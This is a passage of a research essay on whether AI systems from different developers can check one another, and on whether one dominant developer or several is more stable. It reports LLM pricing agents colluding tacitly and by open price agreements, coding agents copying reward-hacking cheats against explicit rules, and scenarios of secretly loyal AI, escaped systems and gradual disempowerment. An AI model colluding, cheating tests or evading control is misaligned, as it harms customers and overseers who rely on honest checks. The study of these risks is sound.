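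Pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Joint mistakes rose slightly under another method, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps to explain why. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults, the same reduction in ρ would lower the share that both miss from about 10% to 8%. Halving each checker's miss rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 would lower that share to about 4%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from a rival. By the same formula, the reviewers with the half-shared blind spot have a correlation of 0.44, a little above the 0.39 that Kohli measured, so the example is fairly realistic.

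The models in all four studies and the forecasting comparison answered separately and could not copy or conspire, so the results show shared flaws. However, the tests used examination questions, forecasts and factual claims, not attempts to catch another AI misbehaving. The models' flaws could overlap more or less in that task.

### AI sellers that keep prices high

An AI system that is independent of the one it checks still needs a reason to act. Markets are a good place to study motives because sellers seem to have opposed interests, and economists can calculate the prices sellers would charge if they competed.

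Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for rival firms over many rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or avoiding price wars. The agents could not send messages and were not told that their rival was a computer, but they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. The result held in a revised version of the study with GPT-5.2.

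To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. Small changes in the instructions also affected prices. Mentioning that a lower price could increase sales led agents to charge less, though still more than the competitive level.

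These firms used the same model, which may have made it easier for each agent to predict the other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixed models from four providers in a market with four sellers and 200 rounds. Each unit cost a seller 1.00 to supply. In ordinary competition, the price would be 1.33 and each seller would earn 0.08 a round. If all four charged 2.05, as a single owner of all four would, each would earn 0.20. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each had a strong incentive to undercut.

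When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible extra profit, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion. Gemini tended to make a mixed market more collusive by opening with high prices that others could follow. It then earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced just below it. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

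Lee used each provider's cheapest model and kept reasoning to a minimum, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar effect with models of different sizes, where the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

This is collusion in its effect, since each seller holds back because the others do. It is less clearly deliberate, because the sellers never made an agreement. The result is consistent with Drexler's argument, since a few sellers who meet repeatedly and see one another's prices satisfy several of his conditions for easy collusion. But it shows that systems can collude without communicating, and that using several companies' models is not enough to prevent it.

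It also shows how easily a designer can mistake rivalry for opposed motives. In Lee's market, high prices raise the four sellers' combined profit from 0.33 to 0.80 a round, so the sellers share a strong interest in keeping prices high. A critic that gains exactly what the proposer loses has no common interest with it. A developer can write those rewards into an experiment, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can train a powerful AI to have exactly opposed goals.

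### Open agreements between AI systems

AI sellers that can talk to one another sometimes collude openly and deliberately. In the simulated auctions described in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, sellers suggested minimum prices and asked their rivals to agree. A seller running on DeepSeek's R1 wrote, "Propose min ask at 70 USD to protect profits".

But an agreement helps colluders only if they keep it. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Drexler would expect this kind of betrayal, at least from systems with present abilities, but it helped customers only because GPT-5.6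 Sol wanted their business.

Evidence on whether instructions can prevent collusion is mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling agents not to collude brought prices down. However, Lee cites a study of AI firms by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

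Agents can also fail to check one another when they have no common prize. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so a correct solution would fail. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to satisfy it. In the team experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions and, usually, whether the system had accepted them.

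| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team's first round, with no earlier work to see | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |
| In the same networks, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |

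The agents were mainly copying a method they had seen work, and they seem to have taken the word "accepted" as permission. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not.

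Copying can't explain the 33% of agents that cheated in the first round, when there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Agents working alone also cheated much more often when they read it, in 30 of 68 cases. Many copies of one model responded to the sentence in the same way, which is a shared flaw. There is no sign of deliberate collusion, since a message from the cheater recommending its method made no difference and the agents had no joint reward to protect.

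Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and one kind of task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating did not always spread, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule on a second problem.

Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This gives some support for mixing models in a team, since one like Claude Opus 5.5 would be likely to report such faults. But it would be unwise to rely on a brand. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

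Warnings from honest agents can reduce cheating if they come early. When agents could see the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

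## One dominant developer or several: which is more stable?

AI systems from different developers can restrain one another only while no single developer or system is strong enough to ignore the rest. Some people want to preserve that balance. Others expect a world of several comparable powers to end in disaster eventually, and think one well-run authority would be more stable. They often disagree because they mean different things by "stable".

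### Three meanings of "stable"

An arrangement is durable if the same people or systems stay in power. It is peaceful if it avoids large wars. It is correctable if people can still notice mistakes and fix them, including the mistake of letting the wrong people take charge.

A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years would be durable, and it might be peaceful if nobody were strong enough to fight it. But it would not be correctable, because people who suffered under a bad law could change neither the law nor the ruler. A democracy that replaces its government every few years is less durable but much more correctable.

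Past dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could desert or disobey. A ruler who replaced those people with loyal AI would have fewer such weaknesses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently losing any realistic means of restoring it. People in such a world could be numerous and rich but still unable to correct anything important.

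### The case for a single authority

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code would count if nearly everyone followed it and enforced it on the rest.

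A singleton could therefore contain many competing companies. Conversely, a dominant developer is not a singleton while a government can still overrule it.

A singleton is attractive because it can solve problems that independent powers can't. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a race to colonise space that wastes the resources there. With AI, it could impose a common rule that racing developers may want but can't enforce themselves, and stop a reckless group from finishing a dangerous model.

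Bostrom also sets out the case against a singleton. When one country is badly run, other countries may overtake it or invade it, its people may emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours may inspire reform. None of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton. A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within itself. Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable", in the sense of durable, but a bad singleton could be durable too.

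### How one project could end up governing the world

The research organisation Forethought describes how a dominant developer might become a singleton in *AGI and World Government* (2026):

1. The project's governing board decides whose instructions its AI will follow.
2. The AI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence and nobody else does.
3. The project uses it to automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and stop them from building their own.
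4. No outsider acts in time to prevent this.

Forethought takes this possibility seriously but thinks it is far from certain. It depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long that pace lasts and how much outside help the project needs.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has more force and can take the company over. A government-led project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. Outsiders would find a group of governments even harder to restrain, since the group might control the whole supply of chips.

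Forethought nevertheless tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies to one run by a private company. Company boards are not designed to govern political power, and an AI built by a company might obey the company's chief executive. The company's project, which outsiders could stop most easily, therefore also has the weakest internal checks. Forethought would make the coalition's arrangements temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years, which would make them easier to correct.

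### The case for several developers

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to concentrate power, partly because it would be bigger. It would also remove the rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably work so closely with the American government that the two would no longer be independent.

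A single dominant developer would make a coup easier. Someone inside the project might give its AI a secret loyalty to one person or faction, while it appeared to serve everyone. If the army and the ministries then came to rely on that AI, that person or faction could take control of both. Fewer independent experts could discover the loyalty beforehand, and nobody outside the project would have comparable AI with which to resist.

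The law could restrict a single project, and the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these checks would be as robust as competition from real rivals. A company with competitors has to keep its customers to survive, whereas a single project would observe the checks as a matter of policy, which it could abandon if it were very powerful.

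Hadshar and Davidson are much less sure how centralising would affect racing. One project would mean less racing within the West, but governments could also restrain several projects by regulation. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China and more time to be careful, or it might provoke China into speeding up. Overall, they call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

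The single Western project they consider would still face a Chinese rival, so they are not comparing competition with no competition. Someone who accepts their argument could still worry about the race between those two.

### How many developers have to fail

The effect of adding developers depends on how many must fail to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of a serious failure. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, while the chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million.

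| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance with five developers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.00003% |

A single developer with the same 5% chance of failure poses a 5% risk of catastrophe, because no other developer can contain its failure. Five developers are more dangerous than one if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but safer if it takes two or more.

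Help with making a pathogen is close to the case where one failure is enough to cause the harm. A terrorist can use whichever model is most permissive, so the care taken by four developers doesn't prevent an attack if a fifth is careless. A single open-weight release can have the same effect, because the developer can't take the model back.

Having several developers can help prevent a seizure of power. If the head of one of five developers tried to use its AI to take over a country, the government could turn to the other four for AI of similar strength. The plot would succeed only if most of those four joined it, failed to notice it or could not respond in time. Having several developers also helps readers catch false information, because they can compare one AI's answer with another's unless all the AIs share the same error.

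A single AI system that escapes human control is enough to cause a catastrophe if it can do irreversible damage before anyone responds. If other developers' systems can find it and shut it down, a catastrophe requires several failures.

### What defence, theft and shared flaws change

The same calculation can include defence. Suppose each failure leads to catastrophe unless someone contains it. If the defenders contain half of all failures, the chance of catastrophe with five developers falls from 23% to about 12%. If they contain nine in ten, it falls to 2.5%. Five developers become as safe as one when the defenders contain about 80% of failures.

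The case for having several developers as a safeguard is stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, because defenders can respond to hacking faster. A software company can send its users a fix within days, although many will be slow to install it. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime.

Having a single project instead of several developers could make model theft either less or more likely. A thief facing several developers needs to succeed against only one of them. A single project would also have fewer security systems to guard and probably more help from the government. But Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more determined thieves, and perhaps earlier attacks. If the extra attention raised its chance of being robbed from 5% to 23%, a theft would be as likely as with five developers who each had a 5%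 chance. A successful theft could also end the project's dominance, since the thief would have the same model.

Shared flaws bring the chance that at least one developer fails closer to the chance that all of them fail. Suppose half of each developer's 5% risk comes from a flaw that all five have in common. The chance that at least one fails drops from 23% to 14%, because failures now tend to coincide. The chance that all five fail rises from one in 3.2 million to one in 40. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so the figure of one in 3.2 million is unrealistic. Racing may also raise the 5% risk by making each developer less careful.

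The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a similar thought experiment to defend a multipolar world. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI ends up in control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will share those values. People might gain influence by joining coalitions among the AIs, as small countries do with other countries.

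If ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. The argument for a multipolar world therefore requires a friendly minority to protect people from an unfriendly majority, which is much harder than four developers containing the failure of a fifth. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for a multipolar world tentative. They also warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought one another persistently.

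### Failure with no villain

The sums so far assume that some developer has to fail. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how a multipolar world could destroy itself without any one company or AI being to blame, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His main story, the "Production Web", goes like this:

1. Competing companies sell AI software that manages businesses better than people do.
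2. Businesses that keep human managers fall behind, so almost all of them adopt it.
3. The automated businesses trade mainly with one another, since people negotiate too slowly. Soon they can make nearly anything, including better software, without human workers.
4. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court. Countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind.
5. People realise that the businesses are maximising production at humanity's expense, but by then they can't live without them or shut them down.
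6. The businesses use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch's story ends the same way if engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or if banks automate instead of being left behind. Competition leads to the same outcome because a business that slows down to protect people loses its customers to a faster one. Making a single company's AI safer, or closing that company, might therefore achieve little. Critch wants AI systems that strongly resist pushing people aside, along with weaker competitive pressure and better ways for companies to cooperate.

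He applies the same reasoning to war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions and starts a war that neither country wanted. Better detectors would help, but so would ending the two countries' reliance on threatening each other.

One objection to the Production Web story is that the companies' owners die too. An AI that served its shareholders well wouldn't leave them without drinking water. The disaster therefore seems to require AI that is seriously misaligned with its owners, and competition alone wouldn't produce it. A defender can answer that the misalignment might grow gradually. Each board might stop checking its AI's decisions because the checks slow the company down, and any board that resumed them alone would fall behind its competitors.

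Another objection is that looking after people costs too little to decide who wins. Suppose one group of businesses reinvests 95% of its income, while another reinvests 90% and spends the difference on keeping people safe and well. If growth rates are proportional to reinvestment, the second group grows almost 700-fold in the time the first grows 1,000-fold, so it falls behind but remains a major power.

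The result is very different if caring for people takes time as well as money. If human supervision halves a business's growth rate, the business grows only 32-fold while its rivals grow 1,000-fold. Critch's story is therefore more worrying if businesses have to wait for human approval of every important decision than if they can protect people with a small share of their income. AI that people could trust to act without waiting would remove much of the disadvantage.

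### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry from businesses to governments and culture. They argue that societies serve human interests fairly well because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. A company has to please customers and keep its workers, and a government needs citizens who pay taxes.

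AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' need for people. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, so people lose wages, and with them the power to strike or boycott. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, which influences what they want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to lobby for more of it.

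This can happen without any AI seeking power, and life may seem comfortable for a long time. In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide the economy's direction. In the worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI compete with people who work alone. If the teams are more efficient but their members follow the AI's judgment instead of their own values, important work could gradually stop reflecting those values before AI has replaced anyone.

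Davidson rejects part of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People may lose their wages, but the income will go to the machines' owners, who by default will be human. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax the proceeds. Wealth would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still be in charge.

He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could all lose control if they had honest AI advisers. There are few such leaders, their advisers would warn them, and they would have every reason to agree on a remedy. He thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those. Because the process would be slow, people could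 also study it and respond as it happened.

Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Shareholders' rights depend on government enforcement, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be among the institutions that drift away from human interests. Davidson's point about the small number of leaders is stronger, since a few people who all stand to lose can negotiate.

When Davidson tries to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models. In this scenario, the people who hand the most control to imperfect AI get ahead, and the rest come to see this as normal, while a shrinking minority objects. Adding developers may make a coup harder, but it may also make a slow loss of control more likely, because it is harder to get 20 companies to agree than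 three.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend towards disempowerment could split or reverse. If he is right, society would be easier to correct than Kulveit and colleagues fear, but less peaceful. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden upheaval before the AI arrives.

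### Would several powers stay several?

A multipolar world also has to last if it is to keep anyone in check. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple condition for two power-seeking AIs, the first of which attacks as soon as it can. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare its attack, D the time the follower needs to prepare its defence, and L the follower's lag. The leader ends up alone if

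A < L + D.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a follower needs 10 to prepare a defence. A follower two weeks behind is ready after 24 days, in time to survive the attack. A follower 93 days behind, roughly the gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders in December 2026, is ready only after 103 days, too late to survive. In an example where followers lag by months and attack and defence take only days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single survivor at 92% or more.

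The model leaves out bargaining and assumes that an attack always works unless the defence is finished. Real AIs might prefer a deal to a war, and a government might intervene. But the model shows why a follower nearly as capable as the leader can still be in danger. It also suggests that people who want a multipolar world should work on making defences quicker to build.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap in ability between two developers even if the time lag between them stays the same. Suppose one developer is three months behind another when AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast. The follower reaches the same point and gets the same speedup three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The follower is still three months behind, but the difference in ability is ten times as large. If research were only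 twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's model improvements, the difference would double.

The follower could narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff, reading its publications, learning from its released models or stealing the unreleased ones. The gap could also narrow if the leader runs short of chips or finds each further improvement harder than the last. None of these is guaranteed to work quickly enough.

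### Are the leaders pulling away?

The evidence from 2026 does not show any one developer pulling ahead of the rest. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174, in late November and called the frontier a two-horse race. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase a week later but described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (in a down round, a company raises money at a lower valuation than before). If a company tied for the lead can have that much trouble with investors, the number of leaders could shrink for financial reasons, whatever happens to the technology.

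It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed models or falling further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the average lag since January was four months, slightly longer than the three months their organisation, Epoch AI, estimated in October 2025. Epoch AI put the difference at 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 93-day lag measured in December comes from a different method, so it does not show that the lag has shrunk again.

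Estimates of China's position relative to the United States seem to conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. According to Business Today's (2026) account of the report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and an American model was ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

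The two organisations measure different things, and a difference of a few per cent on a test can represent months of work. Those months matter more for an attack or a coup than for ordinary economic power, which a follower may be able to limit with a model that is good enough to sell. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests in July and Claude Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot had chosen which results to publish. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

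Public comparisons of models may also become less informative. In late November Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. Parekh (2026) relays the report in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* and writes that one option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. That might prevent misuse, but competitors could no longer learn from those models, while their owner could still use them for research. Public rankings might then show a close race long after one developer had moved well ahead.
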